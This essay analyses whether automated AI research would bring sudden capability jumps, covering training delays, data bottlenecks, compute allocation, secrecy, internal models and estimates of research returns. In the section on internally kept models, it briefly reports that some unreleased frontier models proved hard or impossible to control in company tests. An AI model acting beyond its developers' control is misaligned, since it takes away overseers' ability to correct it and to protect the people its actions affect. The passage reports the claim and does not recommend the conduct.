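### Improvements that don't need a new base model

Davidson thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have shrunk to a month or less by the time it starts, or AI improves a lot without retraining. Better prompts and tools take effect as soon as the company adopts them, as do methods that let a model run on less compute, such as storing its numbers less precisely. If the company halves the compute needed to run its AI researchers, it can run twice as many the same day.

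Post-training can also bring large gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. In July 2026, DeepSeek updated its V4-Flash model by redoing only the post-training, keeping the same structure and size, according to IT之家's *70天超10款模型* (2026).

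Reinforcement learning has its own delay because a model has to finish an attempt at a task before it can learn from the result. If each attempt takes ten hours, the model gets at most two full rounds of feedback a day. More chips would let it make more attempts in each round but wouldn't shorten the rounds. This delay could grow as companies train agents on longer tasks.

### When the data doesn't exist yet

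The filter works on documents the company already has. An idea for teaching a new skill may need data that nobody has collected, and collecting it can take longer than training. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out the case that this would slow an intelligence explosion. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, points out that AI research depends on skills such as research taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters, and that much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, an AI company would first need months of recordings. Its first attempt to use them would then fail, he suspects, and learning how to use them would take longer still. He expects such delays to lengthen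 the takeoff by several years.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds the practice tasks that frontier companies use for reinforcement learning. He says a shortage of human experts holds this work back. For example, the company needs people who are good at hiding malicious instructions in a model's input in order to train models to resist such attacks, and there are few to hire. He also warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

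Sceptics also point to self-driving cars. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. They argue that self-driving cars improved in a similar way but took decades, because safety and practical concerns limited how quickly each version could learn from driving on real roads.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, and that there is little risk of running out. With better software, models can reach the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

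Improving the quality of data will be harder. Companies now get much of their best data from experts. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to make better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks AI can do this by thinking for longer about each example, or by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

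Forethought also expects a "paradigm tax" on new inventions. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist at first. Models that need many examples to learn would understand the new method poorly, and might fall below human level at research that uses it. The company could have AI write a large and varied set of examples, but that takes time and compute. The problem is worst for the most original insights, which are also the most likely to cause a capability jump.

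Forethought argues that these delays lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If each step would have been quicker than the one before, that remains true when every step takes 50% longer. Forethought would be surprised if collecting data made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. But if each generation of AI needed longer real-world trials to get useful data, the proportional delay would grow and could stop the acceleration.

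After an intelligence explosion, AI would still have to learn most ordinary jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce 300 years of experience within four months. That would be plenty for a person to learn from, but far too little for today's models. Forethought expects automated researchers to invent a way of learning from far fewer examples. It expects this to work in the real world because learning methods transfer well between fields. For example, the method used to train a network on chess can also be used for Go, even though the chess network can't play Go. Reed doubts that automated researchers will be good at inventing new paradigms like this, and Forethought is unsure how much language models have improved at learning from little data.

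The two sides disagree less about AI companies' current stage. Forethought accepts that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, especially if models trained on some research tasks don't get better at others. For an estimate made in late 2026, it seems sensible to add several months for an idea that depends on new recordings or expert-built tasks, and no extra time for one like the filter.

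### How companies divide their chips

Even when the data for an idea is ready, the company still needs chips, which it is usually using for something else. At OpenAI, final training runs made up about 10% of spending on research and development compute in 2024. To check whether other companies were similar, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the share-sale documents of two Chinese companies and estimated 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest of the money paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models.

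AI labs also need chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its models. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have to share chips with the rest of their parent companies, which also use them for work such as serving Google's cloud customers and recommending content. Epoch AI's first guess is that each lab gets about half of its parent's compute.

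Demand from customers can rise suddenly. The Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new users in July 2026 because a surge in use had left it short of compute, according to a Nikkei report cited by 大和総研 (2026). OpenAI was gathering large amounts of compute to serve GPT-6 Astra when it launched the model in September, according to 钛媒体's *模型发布当天就过时*. Researchers at such a company may lose chips just as their ideas are ready for testing.

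A new method therefore has to displace something, which may be the training run already under way. Suppose the company is t days into a run of L days when it finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of G. If it carries on, it gets the planned model in L − t days. If it restarts with the new method, it gets an equally good model in L/G days. Restarting is faster when

G > L / (L − t)

Restarting a 100-day training run to use a new insight saves time only if the insight makes training more than 1.25 times as efficient on day 20, 2 times on day 50 or 5 times on day 80. An ordinary 1.2-fold gain would justify a restart only in the first 16 days, so the company would normally save it for the next run. A thirtyfold gain would justify one as late as day 96. Fixed training plans therefore delay small insights much more than large ones, as long as the company trusts its tests enough to throw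 away weeks of work.

Some changes don't require a restart. Engineers could apply the new filter to the documents the model hasn't been trained on yet, although the gain would be smaller. Changing the model's architecture partway through training would be harder.

Companies with spare chips can start a second training run without stopping the first. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had historically used about 100 times as much for each full generation as for the one before. Companies kept building data centres in the meantime, so they had more compute relative to the size of their runs. The spare compute won't last if they return to much larger runs, as Epoch AI expects them to.

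### What automated planners could change

Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips stand idle between runs, after failures and during debugging. Agents could fill many of these gaps. If a company's chips are busy 60% of the time during experiments and agents raise that to 90%, the company can run one and a half times as many experiments on the same hardware.

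Agents could also reorder the queue whenever a new result comes in, instead of waiting for a weekly meeting. They could pause a less important run, give its chips to an urgent test, and resume the run later. At night, when fewer customers use the company's models, agents could lend some of the idle chips to researchers. A small test might then wait hours for chips instead of days. The largest runs would benefit less because each has to displace many other jobs at once, and because executives will probably want to approve decisions that affect customers or the next product.

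A company can't train a model on chips that haven't arrived or in a data centre that has no power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Agents can help a company decide what to order, but they can't make a supplier deliver early or release the company from a contract. Renting is sometimes quicker, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX, but it works only when another company has chips to spare. Epoch AI believes engineers can add new chips partway through a run, so late deliveries don't have to delay its start.

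### Finding what holds up a particular idea

An estimator can usually find the obstacle by asking these questions in order:

1. **Can the team apply the idea to a finished model?** If so, the idea doesn't have to wait for a new base model. A better prompt might take days and a new round of post-training might take weeks.
2. **If the team had all the chips it wanted tomorrow, would it have the data to start?** If not, data collection is the obstacle. The estimate should include time to hire experts, build and check the tasks, and wait for any real-world results.
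3. **If the data and code are ready, why hasn't training started?** If the team is waiting for chips, the obstacle is the compute plan. The wait lasts until the next planned run, unless the gain is large enough to justify a restart or the company has spare capacity.
4. **Once training starts, how long will it take?** From this point the run itself is the obstacle. The company can shorten it by accepting a smaller improvement in the model.

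The data for the filter already exists, but the filter needs a new base model to deliver its full gain, so it has to wait for a place in a training run and then for that run to finish. A plan to teach a model to manage a year-long construction project would have to wait for data, because somebody would need to record such projects or build realistic simulations of them. Giving the company's agents better tools for finding bugs would not require a new base model, and the agents could start using them the same day.

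## Accounting for how findings spread within and between companies

Once the filter's training run finishes, one company has a better model. Other teams and companies benefit only after they hear about the filter and get it working in their own models. This takes months when people do it. Automation will probably speed it up within companies, but may not between them.

### How a finding spreads among people

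A researcher at a rival company might read about the filter in a paper that leaves out the important settings, or hear about it from a new colleague who remembers the idea but doesn't have the code. The rival's engineers then write their own version for documents they have cleaned differently, and their first attempt might capture half the gain. They may use it only on web pages at first and extend it to code and scientific papers in the next model.

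If the filter triples training efficiency and five companies adopt it three months apart, the gain takes a year to spread to all of them. Each adoption raises the geometric mean of the five companies' efficiency by about 25%, so the industry seems to improve steadily, but the best model gets the whole gain at the first adoption.

The spread of findings can still make the best model's progress smoother, because rivals improve what they copy. If they publish their improvements, the first company can use them in its next model, and the original insight is refined over several generations of models. A company that keeps its findings secret loses this help, though it might not need the help if it has enough AI agents.

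### What changes inside a company

Because agents can share code and logs immediately, they could test the flagship team's filter in every project that might benefit, including a small, cheap model whose developers haven't had time to try it. Each training run would then use more of what the company already knows.

The tests would use a lot of experiment compute. Trying 20 new changes in each of 12 projects takes 240 tests. Checking whether the changes work together takes many more, since 20 changes form 190 pairs in each project, or 2,280 in total. Agents would have to predict most of these results or skip the tests. They might also duplicate one another's work.

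False findings would spread as fast as true ones. If an agent mistakes a lucky result for an improvement, a dozen projects could adopt it before anyone repeats the experiment. Companies also have a security reason to limit what each agent can read, because an agent with access to every log could leak all of them.

### Secrecy and rediscovery

A company's lead from an insight lasts until a rival learns of it or rediscovers it, and then gets it into a model. Automation could lengthen the first step or shorten it, as these made-up figures illustrate:

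| Situation | Rival gets the idea | Rival builds it in | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research and the idea leaks | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Agents do the research and the idea leaks | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| Agents keep the idea secret and rediscovery is slow | 8 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| Agents keep the idea secret and rediscovery is fast | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |

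Companies already treat findings about automated research as valuable secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment of the company, calling that evidence "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If agents do most of the research, fewer employees will know the details, so rivals will learn less by hiring them.

Keeping a model internal also makes distillation harder, because rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. This could matter a lot. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. But distillation mainly helps a rival catch up with less compute, and doesn't by itself produce a model better than the original.

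A rival's AI agents may find the same insight without a leak. They have access to the same public papers and were trained on much of the same text, so they will probably generate many of the same ideas. They can also test more of them than human researchers could. An insight that follows naturally from published work might stay exclusive for only a few weeks, while one that depends on an unusual dataset or a very large experiment could do so for much longer.

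### Reasoning models after o1

Reasoning models show how much an announcement can speed up the spread of a finding. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, and no rival released a comparable model over the next ten months. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview and reported that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME and MATH.

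OpenAI had given its rivals an approach to try by announcing that o1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning and improved with more training and more time to think. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train models on the reasoning. DeepSeek still caught up on those benchmarks, but it may have begun similar work before September, so the ten weeks aren't a reliable measure of how long copying takes.

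Whether o1 was a capability jump depends on the measure. On the AIME mathematics exam, OpenAI reported scores of 9% for GPT-4o, 45% for o1-preview and 74% for the full o1, which it had not yet released. The gain was much smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page gives the model 134 points, compared with 128 to 130 for models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released in the previous four months.

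As other companies adopted the method, its effect on the industry looked more like a faster trend than a jump. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated, and this seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. The acceleration may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. An insight can therefore produce a jump in mathematics at one company, a modest gain in general ability, and faster progress across the industry.

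### Does easy copying keep leads short?

A company's lead from a new method may be short because methods are easier to copy than to invent. Knowing that an approach works spares a rival many failed experiments, and a rival with more chips may benefit more from the method than the company that invented it. A small company would need a year or two to build a large data centre, and by then the biggest companies could have copied its idea and used it at a much larger scale.

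The gaps between public models support this view. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The average gap on its index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

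However, the Chinese companies never closed the gap. Every model at the frontier during that period came from the United States. Having fewer chips may explain part of the delay, but easy copying has clearly not been enough for them to catch up.

A lead of the same length also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If software becomes ten times as efficient each year, a rival four months behind needs about 2.2 times as much compute to match the leader. If it becomes a hundred times as efficient each year, the same rival needs about 4.6 times as much, and would have to cut its lag to two months to keep the efficiency gap from growing.

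These comparisons also depend on what companies release. If the leader has a better model that it uses only internally, its real lead is longer than public scores suggest.

### Models that companies keep inside

Companies have always had their best models before the public. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch. OpenAI planned to release that model, but in 2026 companies also began to discuss keeping frontier models internal indefinitely.

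The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security.

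The sources were anonymous and the report didn't measure the gap, so "far more powerful" can't be converted into months of progress. There is some public evidence of what the unreleased models can do. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Anthropic's August risk report described "Model 2", an internal model that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which it called one of many exploratory versions it trains as part of normal research.

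Model 2's advantage was larger in research. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. An internal model can therefore improve later public models even if the company never releases it.

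Companies sometimes release a model to only a few outsiders. Anthropic, for example, was already using Mythos Preview heavily when only certain customers had access to it. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found several such limited releases in the first five months of 2026. An estimate should therefore specify who can use a model instead of just labeling it "public" or "internal".

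### Telling an actual jump from a visible one

A jump in the best model that exists may not appear in public models, and public models can jump when the best model has improved steadily:

| | Public models jump | Public models don't jump |
|---|---|---|
| **The best existing model jumps** | The company releases the new model immediately | The company keeps the model internal or releases weaker versions in stages |
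| **The best existing model improves steadily** | The company withholds several models, then releases the latest | The company releases improvements regularly |

Suppose a company normally releases models two months after it starts using them. It then releases nothing for six months while its internal models improve at the usual pace. When it next releases a model, the public gets at least six months of progress at once. This release only brings public models back to roughly where the old trend would have put them, even though it looks like a jump.

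If the company releases its newest model without the usual two-month wait, public models will be two months ahead of their old trend. Skipping the wait can't put them any further ahead. So if the new model is nine months ahead of that trend, the company's internal progress must have sped up. Only scores from the unreleased models in between can show whether it sped up gradually or in one jump.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard this test is to apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. But Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outsiders estimated Mythos was on trend on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably includes more internal benchmarks, showed a sharper rise. Because the result can depend on the measure, an estimator should choose the measure before looking for a jump.

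The most useful evidence would be scores for a company's successive internal models on the same tests, dated by when staff began using each model. Release dates don't account for the time a model was in use inside the company before release. If the scores rose gradually before a sudden public improvement, that would mean the company had released accumulated progress. A sharp rise between two consecutive internal models, with little time between them, would be evidence of an actual jump.

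Outside evaluators have begun to get access to the models needed for such a comparison. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's later assessment of Anthropic also used performance data on unreleased models. In contrast, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, so their doubling time of 3.6 months describes only the progress outsiders can see.

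Even this evidence can arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded in November that models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If automated research cut the time from an idea to a model to under four months, Anthropic could have used those July models to build a new one before outsiders read the review.

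## Adding up the delays: does faster research mean sudden gains?

The filter is a small change that needs little testing. A new architecture would need much more. Suppose one takes six months of human work, four months of experiments and a three-month training run. The table adds one improvement in each row, and all its numbers are illustrative:

| | Human work | Experiments | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
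| People do the research | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months | 13 months |
| Agents do the human work ten times as fast | 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 7.6 |
| Experiments also take half as long | 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 5.6 |
| The training run also shrinks to a month | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 |

Speeding up the human work saves the most, 5.4 months. By Amdahl's law, nearly all further savings have to come from experiments and training.

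A total of 3.6 months is optimistic for late 2026. If people still do two of the six months of human work, reading results and choosing what to do next, the second row comes to 9.4 months instead of 7.6. Halving the experiments is about what Jaffe and Sherburn found for the best model on single-chip problems, and larger experiments may not shrink as much. Another drawback is that the one-month run uses only a third of the compute on the same chips. For a new architecture, a total between 5.6 and 9.4 months is more plausible.

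### Why a faster trend makes each idea worth less time

Whether the architecture's arrival looks like a jump depends on the trend at the time. This formula converts a gain in efficiency into months of ordinary progress:

months of progress = 12 × log(gain) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold gain equals 12 months of growth. If automated research raises growth to 100-fold a year, the same gain equals six months of growth.

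The trend can become that steep without any large insights. Ten insights a year that each raise efficiency by 26% compound to a tenfold gain. If insights of the same size arrive twice as often, the year's twenty insights compound to a 100-fold gain.

The improvement from one model to the next can still grow. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each model has about three times the effective compute of the last. At 100-fold a year, each has ten times as much. Users would see a bigger improvement at each release than before, even though research had sped up smoothly. If the company trained a model every three months instead, the improvements would shrink back to their old size.

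### The burst while the delay is falling

Models can also improve unusually fast for a while as the delay shrinks. Suppose the delay falls from 13 months to four over a period of three months. At the start, the newest model contains only ideas that are at least 13 months old. By the end, the newest model contains ideas from as late as one month before the period began, so models have gained a year of discoveries in three months.

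If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, the company gets a tenfold gain in a quarter that would usually bring a 1.8-fold gain. If it puts all those ideas into one model, capability jumps, even if none of the ideas was exceptional. The gain would be somewhat smaller than tenfold, because some of the older ideas would overlap with newer ones or be out of date.

The company also needs enough compute to test the ideas. At any time, it has 13 months' worth of unfinished ideas if the delay is 13 months, but only four months' worth if the delay is four. To clear the extra nine months' worth, it must finish testing ideas faster than new ones arrive. If it can test them k times as fast as they arrive, clearing this backlog takes 9/(k − 1) months, which is three months if k is 4 and nine months if k is 2.

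Suppose the company's chips are already fully occupied when agents halve the compute each test needs. Then k is 2, and models improve twice as fast as usual for nine months, then slow to their usual rate. The backlog would be even harder to clear if the agents also produced more ideas, since the new ideas would compete for the same chips.

### When better models do the research

If AI does the research, a better model is also a better researcher, so it can speed up work on its successor. Progress might then keep accelerating, or it might slow as ideas get harder to find. In simple mathematical models, the outcome depends on the *returns to software research*, or r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

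Suppose AI does all of a company's research using a fixed stock of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling of cumulative research effort takes twice as much work as the one before.

- If r is 1, a doubling of effort doubles the number of AI researchers. Twice as many researchers then do twice as much work, so the next doubling takes the same time.
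- If r is 2, the number of researchers quadruples, and the next doubling of effort takes half as long.
- If r is 0.5, the number of researchers grows only 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write the rule in terms of software doublings:

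next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is at most 1. It allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and for extra labour being less useful without extra compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months. Their median guess is that full automation would immediately make this eight times as fast, so that a doubling took about 11 days. From that starting point, with p set to 1 and no limit on how good software can get, the rule gives these results:

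| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 20 months |
| 1 | the same | 3.8 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.4 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.2 months |

Ten doublings would take 30 months at the old pace. Even when r is well below 1, the initial speed-up makes all ten arrive sooner, although by the end each doubling takes longer than it did before automation. A lower p would bring the other rows closer to the row for r = 1.

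### How well do we know r?

If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. For example, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1.

Eth and Davidson looked at how quickly software had improved in several fields, and argued that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) had got a lower figure from computer chess, while Ho and Whitfill later made estimates for several areas of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these with a new estimate of r for the efficiency of running AI models, as opposed to training them:

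| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli, running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how fast software efficiency has grown. If research inputs tripled each year, Anson Ho's estimate of efficiency growth gives an r of 2.1, with a range from 0.6 to 3.6.

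Scale-dependent improvements could also lead to overestimates of r for a company with a fixed stock of chips. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available training compute, so progress would stop soon after compute stopped growing.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the higher estimates of r would imply. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and say there is no direct evidence on how much training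 runs and other slow processes would hold progress back.

### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden turned their rule into a forecast. Their simulation begins with 900 times the present labour, as in Forethought's interviews. They then draw three unknowns at random many times over:

- **The initial speed-up** in software progress is between 2 and 32 times.
- **The returns to research**, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6. They fall steadily as software improves and reach zero at its limit.
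- **The room for improvement** before software reaches that limit is between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

The results are rough probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20% | 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to growing compute. Their simulation holds compute fixed, so fitting three years of progress (the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT) into one year would require six years' worth of software improvements. They think 30 years of progress in one year is impossible without a completely new approach to AI, because efficiency would have to improve by about 30 factors of ten.

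These probabilities assume that full automation arrives and that nobody pauses the research to check that it is safe. The simulation also assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and experiment compute, the top of Davidson's range, which makes acceleration easier. On the other hand, companies will probably keep adding chips, which would speed up progress. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

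The simulation can't show whether gains would come suddenly, because smooth progress is built into it. But it shows how quickly a large insight might lose its importance. If a year brought three years of progress, a tenfold gain in efficiency would equal four months of progress at that pace. If a year brought ten years of progress, the same gain would equal about five weeks.

### Feedback that comes in steps

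The simulation assumes that each improvement helps with research immediately, but a new base model can't help until the company has trained it. *Generation time* is the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this delay greatly changes what feedback can do.

Suppose a model's research ability is A, which starts at 1, and each generation adds A² to it. With a generation time of four months, A rises to 2, then 6, and reaches 42 after a year. Four months later it is 1,806. If the same improvements fed back continuously, A would become infinite after four months.

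A can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If it halves each time, from four months to two and then one, infinitely many generations fit into eight months. If it falls more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of its original length, infinitely many generations would take an infinite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. It concludes that explosive progress would, by default, be faster than exponential but never reach infinity.

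In practice this may be little comfort, since going from 1 to 1,806 in 16 months would still be extraordinary. A fixed generation time also makes progress more sudden. In the example, the models improve by successive factors of 2, 3, 7 and 43, and each gain is larger than people would have expected from the earlier trend. So if research keeps accelerating but training runs don't get shorter, capabilities will probably grow in larger and larger jumps.

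Improvements that don't need a new base model could fill some of the gaps between base model releases. The more these improvements contribute to progress, the smoother it will be.

### Could progress accelerate while people still do some of the research?

Many estimates of r describe research that AI does entirely by itself. Two economic models from 2026 address whether progress could start to sustain its own acceleration while people still do some of the research.

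Tadepalli, who works at GovAI, separates two ways AI can improve as a researcher. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Simpler models combine the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

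In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take on new tasks fast enough. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks that still need people hold up research. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company just spreads the same compute over more work.

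To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's finding that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, because efficiency has grown barely faster than the number of researchers.

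Tadepalli then drew values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. The draws only cover the range of published estimates, so this isn't a 49% probability of an explosion. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. If AI companies published how quickly their models were becoming more efficient, outsiders could make much better forecasts.

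The capability estimate is probably too high, because it relies on METR's self-contained tasks. The model also leaves out experiment compute and training time. It tests whether AI labour could replace human labour quickly enough, so a company could pass this test and still run short of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback loop in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. They find that a model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute grows 2.7-fold. When r is 1, the loop can sustain itself if each extra point raises research productivity by about 15%.

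Cunningham and colleagues compare this with what has happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. In the same period, AI's effect on engineers' productivity rose from roughly nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. That is a gain of about 9% per point, so the loop had a little over half the strength it needed. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is growing.

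A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. Suppose the loop has strength s, where 1 is the minimum needed to sustain itself. Their equations imply that if a company keeps adding chips and staff at a steady rate, the company's methods will eventually improve at least 1/(1 − s) times as fast as they would without the loop. A loop with half the necessary strength (s = 0.5) would therefore at least double the pace.

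The acceleration might also be narrow. Agents could get much better at optimising algorithms, writing code and doing mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while improving more slowly at everything else. A company might then see a jump in the abilities that help its own research long before its customers notice one in the abilities they use.

### Naam's objection

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that progress is too hard to sustain for faster research to become an intelligence explosion. Ideas get harder to find, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing down. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to keep itself going, "let alone run away". He still expects AI to improve very fast compared with other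 technologies.

The history of other fields supports him. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

Naam draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures left the loop short by less than a factor of two. Much of the difference could come from how much AI really helps researchers. The table applies their method to the three estimates of staff productivity at Anthropic. The last column assumes that labour has half the weight in research, with compute making up the rest:

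| Gain in staff productivity | How many times stronger the loop must be | The same, if labour has half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4× (Anthropic's staff) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 2.5× (Kwa) | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 1.55× (Redwood) | 5.6 | 11 |

The two lower estimates give roughly Naam's range once compute is included, so his figure reasonably describes the average since early 2025.

The average is a weaker guide to the future because it hides any recent improvement. Suppose that staff did become four times as productive over those 16 points, but the first eight points made them only 1.2 times as productive. Each of the last eight would then have raised productivity by about 15%, the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated. The loop would have become strong enough to sustain itself even though its average strength over all 16 points was still well below that threshold.

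Diminishing returns alone also don't rule out an explosion, because r already accounts for them. When r is 1.2, each improvement is harder to find than the last, but the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for it. To show that progress must fade after full automation, Naam would need evidence that r is below 1, and the published estimates are too uncertain to establish whether it is.

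If the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs, the formula above implies that progress becomes about 11–25% faster. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, the loop is probably stronger than Naam thought. But some of the doubling could be a temporary burst from shorter delays, which would be little evidence of the loop's strength. Naam accepts that he could be wrong, and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

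### When it might start, and how far it might go

METR's estimate was also the main reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecast in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

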